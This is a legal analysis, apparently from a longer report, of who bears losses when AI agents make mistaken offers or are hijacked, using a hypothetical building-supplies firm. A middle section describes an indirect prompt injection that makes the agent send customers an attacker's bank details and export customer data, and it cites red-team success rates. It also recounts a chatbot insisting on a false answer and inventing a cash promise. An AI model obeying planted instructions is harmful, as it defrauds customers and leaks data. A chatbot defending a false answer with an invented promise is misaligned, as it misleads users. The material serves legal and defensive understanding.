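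A majority of four judges found Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The majority held that the programs had formed contracts although nobody knew of the trades in advance. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, they looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. The test was whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the default price, and had acted to take advantage of this. They found that he had not, because he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

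Northgate's dispute with the contractor is simpler in this respect, because a court can examine what the contractor personally knew. The test matters more if the contractor's purchasing agent negotiated the discount. If the contractor told it to target suppliers whose AI agents give absurd discounts, that would show the necessary knowledge. Telling it to get the best price would not be enough, and Northgate might then have no defence even if any human buyer would have spotted the error. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. That seems a better test for AI agents, because the majority limited their reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and no programmer decides in advance how a language model will answer an offer.

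The majority also held that the traders' mistake was to assume that Quoine's platform would work properly. That is not a mistake about a term of the contract, which unilateral mistake at common law requires. The contractor could say the same of Northgate's assumption about its agent. But Northgate's agent, unlike both trading programs in *Quoine*, did not work as its owner intended. Its email is closer to the listing in *Digilandmall*, an earlier Singapore case in which a website priced laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854. The buyers knew that the price was a mistake, so they had no contract.

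### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's guide (2025) explains that, under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The agent's email would therefore be attributed to Northgate.

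Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the contractor could not rely on the email if Northgate "could not reasonably have expected the action" and the contractor knew, or should have known, that Northgate did not expect it. UNCITRAL wrote this article mainly for AI systems whose outputs are hard to predict, so the rule does not depend on a programmer's state of mind.

Northgate's cap could count against it, because a firm that forbids discounts above 10% has plainly considered that its agent might offer one. The contractor could therefore argue that Northgate should have expected the email. Northgate would answer that it expected an occasional 12% discount, not 60%. The guide gives Northgate some support. It records a view that an action is unexpected if the party, knowing of it from the outset, would have refused the deal or insisted on fundamentally different terms. On either reading,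 Northgate's argument would be weaker the second time its agent offered 60%.

Article 8 also lets the parties agree on a different rule. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of model terms for this purpose in contracts between businesses. The European Law Institute had not approved it as of May.

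### The Hangzhou chatbot's promise

A Chinese court has refused to enforce a promise that an AI system made up. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that its answer was right, offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and later suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. Neither side appealed, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*.

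Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report for the newspaper *People's Court Daily*, give the court's four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as a company's messenger, agent or representative;
- the company had not used the chatbot to set or convey its own intentions;
- social and business customs did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise;
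- the company had never indicated that it would accept being bound by what the chatbot generated.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the decision to December 2025 and notes that the full judgment was not public as of February 2026.

The chatbot's lack of legal personality cannot have been enough by itself, because otherwise no automated system could make a contract for its owner. The other reasons mostly favour the contractor over Northgate. Northgate uses its agent to convey prices, trade buyers routinely rely on emailed quotations, and a firm that lets its agent grant discounts has shown that it will honour some of them. Northgate's best argument from the decision is that it never used the agent to convey a discount of 60%. This argument would probably help only if the contractor had reason to know about the limit.

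## Working out who bears the loss when an agent is hijacked

An outsider can also make Northgate's AI agent send a message that nobody at the firm wanted. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in an email enquiry, and the agent follows it. The agent tells 200 trade customers that Northgate has changed banks and gives them the attacker's account details. One customer pays the $90,000 it owes Northgate for roofing materials into that account, and the attacker empties it.

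Northgate has delivered the goods and received nothing. If the customer's payment counts as payment to Northgate, the debt is settled and Northgate loses $90,000. Otherwise the customer must pay again. No reported decision seems to concern a hijacked AI agent, so a court would probably reason from cases about fraudsters who hacked or imitated an email account.

### How planted text produces a genuine email

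The language model receives Northgate's standing rules, the manager's goal and the stranger's email together as text, and has to distinguish the commands from the rest. Developers train models to disregard commands in outside material, but this training sometimes fails, and prompt injection attacks exploit that failure. Northgate's case involves an indirect attack, in which the injected commands reach the agent through something it reads while working, such as an email, web page or file.

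In more typical email payment fraud, a fraudster may "spoof" a business by writing from an address that closely resembles the real one, which an alert reader can notice, or may steal a password and write from the real account, which can leave a record of a strange login. In a hijack, Northgate's own software sends the email with the credentials Northgate gave it. The address and domain are genuine, and receiving servers' checks will not help because they confirm where an email came from, not who instigated it.

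Criminals and researchers have both tried to hijack AI agents. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher, got companies' customer-service chatbots to send phishing emails from the companies' own addresses. He earned over $50,000 in rewards for reporting chatbot flaws. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign from October that added such instructions to false invoices for about $88,000. Neither the Barracuda emails nor the invoices show how often agents obey these instructions.

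### How often the attacks succeed

The best evidence comes from tests in which people or programs attack AI agents on purpose.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 13 leading models | Public competition | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, writing code | Gray Swan's automated attacker | 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with added safeguards |
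| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The competition is the largest of these tests with attacks written by people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts, or about 3.2%, succeeded. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. A Northgate manager who reads only the agent's daily summary might therefore never learn of a hijack.

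Newer models resist these attacks much better. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the next model's resistance to indirect attacks at 99.79%, up from 96.23%. In Gray Swan's test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded less than half as often as attacks on its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat gives the results for Opus 4.8.

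The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one version of a hijacking test run by Gray Swan, a security firm that tests models for several developers. The firm collected 85 records of real agents at work. It replays each record up to the point where outside text comes in, inserts an attack, and checks whether the model does what the attacker wanted in its next turn. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker against Claude models, so the results are a poor basis for comparing different companies' models.

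None of these rates is the probability that somebody will hijack Northgate's agent. Most strangers are less skilled than the test attackers, but they can send as many emails as they like. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 19%. At 3.77%, it would be about 98%. In practice attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one attack will probably resist a similar one. Still, the choice of model matters, and Northgate would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a hijack.

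### Whether the email counts as Northgate's

Under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an ordinary email from Northgate's AI agent is probably Northgate's own act. If a thief had logged in with a stolen password and sent the email, Northgate could argue that it was the thief's act. That argument is harder to make when software that Northgate was running wrote and sent the email.

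Northgate would argue that a tool's acts are attributable to whoever is using it, and the attacker was using the agent at that moment. But Northgate had connected the agent to its inbox and let it act on what it read there, and the attacker sent only one of the many emails the agent received. The customer seems to have the better argument on attribution, but attribution does not determine who bears the loss.

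The customer might argue that the agent had apparent authority to change the payment details. Gelman (2006), in *Email address domain name alone not sufficient to cloak agent*, describes a Massachusetts federal case in which CSX Transportation sued Recovery Express over an arrangement that CSX had made with Albert Arillotta. He had used an email address at Recovery Express's domain. The court held that the domain name alone did not give him apparent authority to bind Recovery Express.

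Besides the domain name, Northgate's customer may be able to rely on months of correct invoices from the same agent, all of which Northgate treated as its own. The hijack itself probably does not defeat apparent authority, which depends on what the customer could reasonably believe and not on why the agent acted. But the customer will have difficulty showing that its belief was reasonable when the bank details suddenly changed, because a business that lets a clerk send invoices has not necessarily led anyone to believe that the clerk can redirect the payments.

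Anti-spam law matters less here because the email advertises nothing. CAN-SPAM's ban on misleading headers still applies, though. Under that ban, even an accurate address counts as misleading if someone gained access to it by false pretences in order to send the message, as the attacker arguably did.

There is a good argument that the attacker originated the email, but Northgate's system sent it, so both may have initiated it. The header rule generally applies regardless of knowledge, so a literal reading could make Northgate liable because the attacker deceived it. A court would probably avoid that result, because the provision is aimed at people who obtain access by deceit. In any case, the customer could not sue under the Act.

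The attacker committed fraud, but Northgate did not, unless a manager discovered the email and kept quiet while customers were still paying. The FTC could allege deception, though it would more likely examine the security failure that allowed the email.

### Court decisions on payment fraud

Most American courts that have faced the problem borrow the "imposter rule" for cheques from Article 3 of the Uniform Commercial Code. The rule covers a fraudster who obtains a cheque by impersonating the person it is meant for. If someone who pays or accepts the cheque was careless, whoever bears the loss can recover from that person "to the extent the failure to exercise ordinary care contributed to the loss" (quoted in Wernick, 2025, *Risk Allocation in Fraudulent Funds Transfers to Cybercriminals*). Courts have generalised the rule to emailed payment instructions by considering who was in the best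 position to prevent the fraud.

| Case | Source of the false email | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|
| *Bile v. RREMC* (Virginia, federal court, 2016) | Hacked account of the payee's lawyer | Payee, $63,000 |
| *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (Sixth Circuit, 2018) | Seller's hacked account | Left for trial, $736,225 |
| *Mobius v. Inoteq* (Western Australia, 2024) | Seller's hacked account | Payer, A$191,859 |
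| *Thomas v. Corbyn* (California, 2025) | Look-alike address | Payer, $475,000 |
| *Yangtze v. Ohio Valley Trackwork* (Ohio, 2026) | Seller's exact address | Payer, $40,000 |

*Thomas* began with an injury claim against a restaurant business, which agreed to pay $475,000 into the trust account of the claimant's lawyers. A week after those lawyers sent over the signed agreement, the defence lawyer received an email that appeared to come from their office and asked for a bank transfer instead of a cheque. According to the law firm WSHB, the warning signs were a slightly wrong email address, a request that arrived twice within minutes, a phone number that did not work, and new instructions that left out the trust account and the claimant's name. The defence spoke by phone to an accomplice who posed as "Head of Finance" at the claimant's law firm, according to Proskauer, and then sent the money.

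The trial judge ordered the defendants to pay again, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the order on 27 May 2025. The appeal court found that the defence had been better placed to stop the fraud, and found no evidence that the claimant or his lawyers were at fault. WSHB adds that a court can reach this conclusion without finding that the payer was negligent. On appeal, the defendants challenged only how the judge applied the test, not the test itself.

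The false email in *Thomas* came from an imitation address, so the case helps Northgate less than it might appear. The Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018) is closer. Don Hinds, a car dealer, agreed to buy 20 Ford Explorers from another dealer, Beau Townsend. A hacker had been inside the email account of Beau Townsend's sales manager for weeks. When Don Hinds offered to pay by cheque, the hacker replied from the manager's real address, asked for a bank transfer "due to some tax related procedures" and named an account in Texas belonging to "K.B. Key Logistics LLC". The hacker also diverted Don Hinds's emails so that the manager saw only some of them. Don Hinds paid $736,225 and collected the cars.

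The trial judge held that Don Hinds had to pay again because Beau Townsend had never received the money. The Sixth Circuit thought this too simple, since Beau Townsend's poor email security might have contributed to the loss. It sent the case back for a trial on how responsible each side was, after which the court could divide the loss between them. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but many of them cite it.

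The Sixth Circuit also considered agency by estoppel, which may suit Northgate's case better than apparent authority. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a business can be liable if it carelessly caused an outsider to believe someone was acting for it, even if it never said so. In *Luken v. Buckeye Parking*, a 1945 Ohio case, a car park closed for the day and blocked its entrance with a log. A 17-year-old got in and posed as the attendant. A regular customer gave him her keys, and he crashed her car. The court let a jury decide whether the company was responsible for appearances it had failed to prevent.

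Northgate's customer could make a similar argument about an agent that strangers could direct by email. But the Sixth Circuit noted that some later Ohio decisions require more than carelessness. Under those decisions, the business must have known about the impostor or presented the impostor as its agent. Northgate knew nothing of the attacker, but it did present the AI agent to customers as its own.

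In *Yangtze RR Fasteners Internatl. USA, Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork, Inc* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2026), the buyer lost even though the false emails came from the seller's exact address. Yangtze had supplied railway materials to Ohio Valley Trackwork for at least 17 years. In December 2021, Yangtze's owner asked the buyer to cancel a cheque and pay electronically. Emails from his address then gave details of a New Mexico bank account in the name of "Lucille A. Tierney DBA Yangtze Railroad Materials". The buyer sent $44,806.70 without phoning to check.

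The trial judge ruled for the buyer, partly because several people at Yangtze could use the owner's email account. The appeal court reversed that decision on 21 April 2026. It held that even if lax security had made the fraud possible, the buyer should at least have called before paying an unknown individual in a state where Yangtze did no business. Abshier, a lawyer in Ohio, believes this is the state's first appellate decision on the question. The court declined to decide whether Ohio should adopt the best-position test because Yangtze had not challenged it. The buyer filed no brief, so the court heard only one side of the argument.

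Mobius, an Australian engineering contractor, protected its email account with only a password. A fraudster got in and sent a customer, Inoteq, new bank details. An Inoteq employee phoned Mobius to ask whether the details had changed, but the line was bad and the employee could not hear that the answer was no. Inoteq then emailed the same account for proof, which the fraudster supplied. Blackmore's *Liability for bank payment fraud* quotes the judge as finding it "astonishing" that Inoteq did not call back. Inoteq paid A$235,400, of which its bank recovered A$43,541, and the court ordered Inoteq to pay the rest again.

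Some courts may not use the best-position test at all. Harrison and Marshall's *Business Email Compromise Fraud* discusses *Peeples v. Carolina Container*, in which a buyer had promised to compensate the seller for any breach of their agreement and then sent the purchase money to a hacker. The court held the buyer to its promise because "contract liability is strict liability". It also doubted that judges should extend a rule about cheques to hacked emails. On this approach, Northgate would start with a strong claim for its $90,000, regardless of its security.

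### Who could best have prevented the loss

Who bears the loss depends largely on how a court words the test. The trial judge in *Yangtze* asked who could best have *discovered* the false payment request, and the appeal court accepted that wording for the purposes of the case. This test nearly always favours the business that is owed the money, because the payer reads the false email and the business usually does not. The Sixth Circuit asked who could best have *prevented* the fraud, which lets a court consider what happened before the email arrived. That test seems better for a hijacked agent, since Northgate made its most important decisions when it set the agent up.

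A customer can still bear the loss when the false email came from the seller's real address, as the payers did in *Yangtze* and *Mobius*. In *Jetcrete v. Austin Truck* (2020), hackers had entered the seller's email account, but a federal judge in Nevada ruled against the buyer because it could have phoned to check the instructions. New bank details are a warning sign whatever address they come from, and hijacking an agent does not change the name on the attacker's bank account. If that account belonged to an unknown individual, Northgate would rely heavily on *Yangtze*.

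The customer can still point to several differences. The agent may have written the false email in its usual style, with the correct signature and invoice number. The Ohio court accepted that a buyer might reasonably miss small discrepancies, but this email may have had none. The attacker also did not need to steal anything from Northgate, because Northgate had decided to let one piece of software both read strangers' emails and write to customers about payment.

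Northgate could also have protected all 200 customers at once. If each customer spent five minutes on the phone checking the new details, the calls would take nearly 17 hours. Ordinary software could check any bank account number in an outgoing email against Northgate's real one in a fraction of a second, and could do the same for the certificate numbers that Northgate's agent invented. By that measure, Northgate was much better placed to prevent the fraud. Northgate would answer that the court has to divide one loss between two parties, and that this customer could have spent five minutes checking before sending $90,000.

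Both precautions were easy and neither party took them, so the loss should probably be shared. The imposter rule's wording and the Sixth Circuit's approach both allow this. If a court put 40% of the responsibility on Northgate, the customer would owe it another $54,000 and Northgate would lose $36,000. Under the existing cases, though, a customer who ignored an unfamiliar account name and did not call should expect to bear most or all of the loss.

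The result should be different if the customer tried to check. If it replied to the email and the agent, still following the planted note, confirmed the new account, a court might say, as in *Mobius*, that asking the same email account is not a proper check. But if the customer called the number on an old invoice and Northgate's AI agent read out the false details, the customer would have taken the precaution that every one of these courts recommends, and Northgate would have defeated it by having the same agent answer the phone. It is hard to see why the customer should then pay twice.

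Northgate could also bear the loss if it failed to pass on an early warning. In *Bile*, a lawyer learned that someone was trying to divert his client's settlement money to a London bank account. He deleted the email and did not tell the other side. Two days later, they received similar instructions from his hacked account and paid. The court held that they did not have to pay again. The lawyer's silence seems to have mattered more than insecure email, which Harrison and Marshall present as the subject of the case. If one of the 200 customers had queried the bank details on Monday and Northgate had told nobody, it would be in a similar position when another customer paid on Tuesday.

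### Whether Northgate was negligent

The customer might also sue Northgate for negligently failing to secure the agent. Inoteq made a similar argument, but the Australian court refused to impose a duty on Mobius to protect its customers from emails sent by a hacker. Hall & Wilcox's *Cyber scammed* explains that foreseeability was not enough to create a duty because Inoteq's loss was purely financial. Inoteq could also have protected itself with another phone call. Its security expert knew little about Mobius's systems and could not say what better protection would have cost or whether it would have worked.

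Blackmore and A&O Shearman both think the decision leaves room for a later court to recognise a duty to take reasonable steps to secure an email account. The decision comes from a relatively low court and does not bind American courts, but courts elsewhere have also been cautious about imposing such a duty. In June 2024, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal overturned a ruling that would have made creditors who email their bank details responsible for protecting their debtors from this kind of fraud, according to Bizcommunity's *Victims of cybercrime*.

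Northgate's customer would have better evidence than Inoteq had. Developers publish test results for prompt injection, and in those for Claude Opus 4.8, extra safeguards cut successful attacks on a coding agent by about 70%. An expert could also estimate the cost of checking bank account numbers in outgoing emails without knowing much about Northgate's other systems. If Northgate had ignored a cheap and obvious check, a court might fairly easily find it careless.

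The question of duty would also remain difficult in many American states, because the loss is purely financial and the two businesses have a contract. California's AB 316 would still let Northgate blame the attacker, who is a person and plainly at fault. A court would have to decide how much weight to give that argument when Northgate should have guarded against the attack.

### Duties to people whose data leaked

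Suppose the planted note also made the agent send the attacker a list of the 200 customers, with their unpaid invoices and their contacts' names and email addresses. Northgate may then have duties even to people who have lost no money.

In the United States, the FTC can treat poor data security as an unfair or deceptive practice. In 2003 the clothing company Guess settled FTC charges that it had not protected customers' data against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a website. In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna compares prompt injection with this older attack and argues that prompt injection is now so well documented that businesses should have a similar duty to guard against it.

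Prompt injection differs from SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent reliably. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". Even when no attack succeeds in a test, the result covers only the attacks tried. It would therefore be unfair to call Northgate's security unreasonable merely because one attack succeeded. A regulator could more fairly ask why an agent that reads strangers' emails could also export the customer list.

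Every American state requires businesses to tell people about certain data breaches, generally those involving listed kinds of sensitive information, such as Social Security numbers, or bank account numbers together with an access code. These laws would often not cover a list of trade contacts and unpaid invoices. Northgate should still warn all 200 customers, because others may be about to pay the attacker and staying silent would count against Northgate under the best-position test.

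European law covers more of this data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about any identifiable person, including a named contact at a customer's firm. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the business that decides why and how to use the data. Northgate is the controller for its customer records, even though a vendor supplied the agent. Secure Agentics, a newsletter on AI security, says a British business "mostly" cannot pass the blame to its supplier. In its example, a prompt injection causes a support agent to email a customer's medical history to a stranger, and the deployer would have to report the disclosure.

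Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. Under Article 33, the controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Both notification duties would probably apply to Northgate's European contacts, since the attacker has their details and is using them for fraud. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

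Northgate and a regulator could disagree about when the 72 hours began if no employee reads the company's messages. Customers might write in on Monday to ask about the strange bank details, receive a reassuring answer from the agent, and reach a human only on Friday. Northgate would say it became aware on Friday. A regulator might accept this but treat the delay as a security failure, since a business should be able to detect breaches.

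A January 2026 report by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, quoted by Secure Agentics, suggests that suppliers may eventually have to take on more of these responsibilities. It says that leaving governance to end users "is unlikely to be workable in all cases". For now, the regulator expects organisations that deploy AI agents to show that they can oversee them.

### Why the attacker may escape hacking law

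The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may not cover the attacker, even though causing a computer to misuse Northgate's email account sounds like hacking. The Act's main offences apply to someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down. A person breaks the law by entering a part of a computer that is off limits, but not by misusing a part they are allowed to enter.

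Khanna argues that this test doesn't cover planted text. The attacker only sent an email to an address that accepts email from anyone. The agent then opened the customer list and the email account with its own valid credentials. Neither the attacker nor the agent bypassed an access restriction, and the agent has no guilty intent.

Prosecutors could reply that the attacker entered through the agent. SQL injection also involves typing into a box open to the public, yet the legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Khanna cites, considers it unauthorised access because it goes against the box's intended function. An inbox is likewise meant for receiving messages, not for taking control of the software that reads them. Prosecutors could also rely on the rule about crimes committed through an innocent helper. These are good arguments, but a court that reads *Van Buren* strictly might say that persuading a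 system to misuse its access is different from gaining access to it.

Another part of the Act does not require access. It applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage to a protected computer without authorisation. Khanna questions whether ordinary language fits this description, but the word "information" seems broad enough to include it. Damage is harder to establish, because the Act defines it as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Northgate's computers worked normally throughout. They sent 200 emails that Northgate did not want, and the customer lost money, but it isn't clear that anything on Northgate's system was damaged.

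Khanna would amend the Act so that it covers an attacker who makes an authorised system act outside its user's aims. The gap matters most when the attacker only copies data or makes an agent send abusive messages. In Northgate's case the attacker has also committed wire fraud, which requires no unauthorised access. Prosecutors would have to find the attacker first. In *Beau Townsend*, the court mentioned only one clue to the hacker's whereabouts, a Google record indicating that someone in Nigeria had set up the Gmail account.

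## Passing the loss on through vendor terms, claims and insurance

Northgate cannot collect from its AI agent, which owns nothing, and it will rarely find an attacker who hijacks the agent. If it owes $1 million for 2,000 unlawful sales calls, it can realistically recover money only from its vendors and insurers. Vendors' standard terms leave nearly all of that loss with Northgate, and so do many ordinary insurance policies.

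### What four vendors promise

A warranty is a promise about how a product will work. An indemnity is a promise to pay for certain claims that outsiders bring against the other party, usually including legal fees. A cap limits how much one party can recover from the other.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) supplement its main agreement with business customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) are those companies' main agreements, and Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (2026) adds conditions for its Agentforce agents. Microsoft's *For Online Services* applies alongside each customer's licensing agreement.

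| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Salesforce | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for what the agent does | The customer, including for content the agent shares | The customer, for all activity under its account | The customer, for the accuracy and legality of AI output | The customer, for any agent it creates |
| Warranty | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | None on accuracy; the service comes "as is" | The service will perform materially as documented | In the licensing agreement |
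| What the vendor's indemnity covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Cap on the vendor's liability | The customer's payments over 12 months | The customer's fees over 12 months | The customer's payments over 12 months | In the licensing agreement |
| Human review | Oversight suited to the task, including "reviewing actions and communications" | The customer must judge where review is appropriate | A separate AI policy adds conditions | The customer must follow a separate code of conduct |

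OpenAI's warranty, indemnity and cap come from the May 2025 text of its main agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such documents, reports that a revised agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 and quotes the same exceptions to the cap. OpenAI's version for US government agencies, approved in April 2026, has the same warranty, indemnity and basic cap.

Vendors revise these terms often. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists changes to its rules on responsible AI use in May, July, August and November, and the table reflects the wording before the November change. A Microsoft customer generally keeps the terms that applied when it bought or renewed its subscription, but Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. Northgate should save a copy of the terms in force when each campaign goes out.

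All four vendors make the customer responsible for its agent, and their terms are broad enough to cover a hijacked agent. Anthropic's terms, for example, make no exception for activity that an outsider caused by planting text in an email.

The terms on human review could put Northgate in breach of contract even if it has broken no law. OpenAI's oversight duty covers its personal agents, called dots, and related features. If Northgate used one of these, sending 20,000 emails without reading them would be hard to reconcile with a duty to review communications. But the duty depends on the task and its consequences, so Northgate could argue that reading a sample was enough.

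Signing an agent's messages "Emma" can also breach the vendor's terms. Salesforce's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires customers to disclose that an Agentforce agent is automated unless a person is in the loop, and it treats any violation as a material breach of the main agreement. The Decoder's *Salesforce makes it clear to customers that generative AI is not to blame* reports that the original policy also required a human to make any final decision that could have legal or other major implications. If that rule applies to prices, an agent that grants discounts by itself may breach it. OpenAI requires customers who create a synthetic voice with its Prompt-to-Voice feature to disclose that the speech is AI-generated, as the FCC's proposed rule would require for calls.

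### Indemnities in both directions

The vendors' indemnities would help Northgate if its agent copied a competitor's brochure into an email and the competitor sued for copyright infringement. They would not cover claims over unlawful calls, misleading subject lines, invented certificates or unauthorised discounts, because those are not intellectual property claims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also exclude trademark claims over the use of AI output in trade, so many advertising disputes would not be covered either.

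Customers also indemnify vendors, sometimes more broadly than vendors indemnify them. Suppose the people Northgate called sue both Northgate and OpenAI. Under the May 2025 agreement, Northgate must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the applications Northgate built or the content its agent produced. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so Northgate's liability to OpenAI would be unlimited. If Northgate's payments for a year were $30,000, OpenAI's liability to Northgate for a faulty product would usually be capped at that amount.

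Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity from its customers, covering claims related to the data they supply or to use that breaches its usage policy and certain other rules. Salesforce requires an indemnity for unlawful use, but its liability cap has no exception for indemnities, so the cap seems to protect Northgate as well as Salesforce.

OpenAI removed the customer's indemnity from the government version of its agreement, which shows that it can offer the product without that clause. This is weak evidence of what Northgate could negotiate, however, because federal law generally stops agencies from agreeing to open-ended indemnities.

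### A $1 million loss and a $30,000 cap

Suppose that a fault in the vendor's product caused all 2,000 unlawful calls, and that Northgate paid the vendor $30,000 over the previous 12 months. The most it can recover under a typical cap is:

$30,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 3%.

Northgate would bear the other $970,000. If a court tripled the damages to $3 million, the vendor's share would fall to 1%. If Northgate negotiated a cap of five times the annual fees, the vendor would pay at most $150,000, which is still only 15% of the original loss.

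Northgate might not recover even $30,000. It must first show that the vendor broke a promise, and Anthropic does not promise that its output will be accurate or error-free. Salesforce does warrant that its services will perform materially as documented, but if they don't, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract and get a refund of prepaid fees for the unused period. If Northgate had paid $30,000 for a year and left after eight months, it would get back $10,000. If Salesforce fixed the fault within 30 days of Northgate's notice, Northgate could not end the contract on that ground and would get no refund.

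Anthropic and Salesforce also exclude indirect and consequential losses, and OpenAI does so with some exceptions. Northgate would argue that the damages it owed to the people it called resulted directly from the fault, while the vendor would argue that they resulted from Northgate's decision to call people without consent. Any dispute with Anthropic would go to private arbitration in San Francisco, and the legal costs could easily exceed $30,000.

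Customers have even less protection when they use beta (test) services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap the company's liability for a beta service at $1,000, and OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Northgate should therefore check whether the feature that sends the messages is still in beta before letting an agent contact customers.

Salesforce may run its agents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If one of those models caused the error, Northgate would have to claim against Salesforce, because it would have no contract with the company that built the model.

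### Getting past the cap

OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic and Salesforce make no such exception, but both apply California law to American customers, and section 1668 of California's Civil Code prevents a business from using a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule also invalidates clauses that merely limit damages for wilful injury.

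A vendor that knew its update made agents ignore opt-outs, and hid this from customers, might therefore be unable to rely on its cap. If it had only tested the update badly, the cap would probably hold, because California courts generally enforce limits on liability for ordinary carelessness in contracts between businesses.

Northgate could also try to reduce what it owes by blaming the vendor, which California's AB 316 allows. This may not help in a negligence case over a financial loss, because under California law each defendant at fault can be liable for the whole of a claimant's economic loss. Northgate might have to pay the builder in full and then seek contribution from the vendor, whose liability cap may also apply to tort claims.

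### Suing the vendor directly

The people who receive Northgate's messages have not agreed to any vendor's liability cap. Whether they can sue the vendor depends on what the vendor did and on the wording of the law they sue under.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software, is the main precedent for a direct claim against a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and employers rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

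In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the main discrimination claims proceed because federal employment laws define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting candidates. Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program, which takes no part in the decision. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants as well. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

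Lin treated the company, not its software, as the legal agent, so the reasoning avoids the objection that software cannot consent to act for anyone. It could extend to a vendor whose product decides which builders to contact and what to offer them. Lee called such companies "shadow principals" because of this kind of influence. The reasoning fits poorly with a vendor that only carries Northgate's messages.

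Salesforce states in its agreement that neither party is the other's agent. That clause would not necessarily defeat a claim like Mobley's, because courts look at how the parties behave. Dish Network's contract with its dealer contained a similar disclaimer, and Dish still lost *Krakauer*.

However, Lin's decision rests on employment statutes that expressly mention agents, while the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's voice rule applies to whoever makes the call. A complaint under the Act named both OpenAI, which supplied the model, and Twilio, which carried the messages, but it does not seem to have produced a ruling on whether either can count as the caller. A model supplier that neither sees the calling list nor dials seems unlikely to be involved enough to meet the FCC's test for initiating a call. A messaging company is more involved in the call, especially if it knows that a customer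 is breaking the law and keeps carrying the traffic.

Even a successful claim against the vendor might not save Northgate money. If the vendor has an indemnity like OpenAI's, it can try to recover the damages from Northgate.

### The FTC and makers of AI tools

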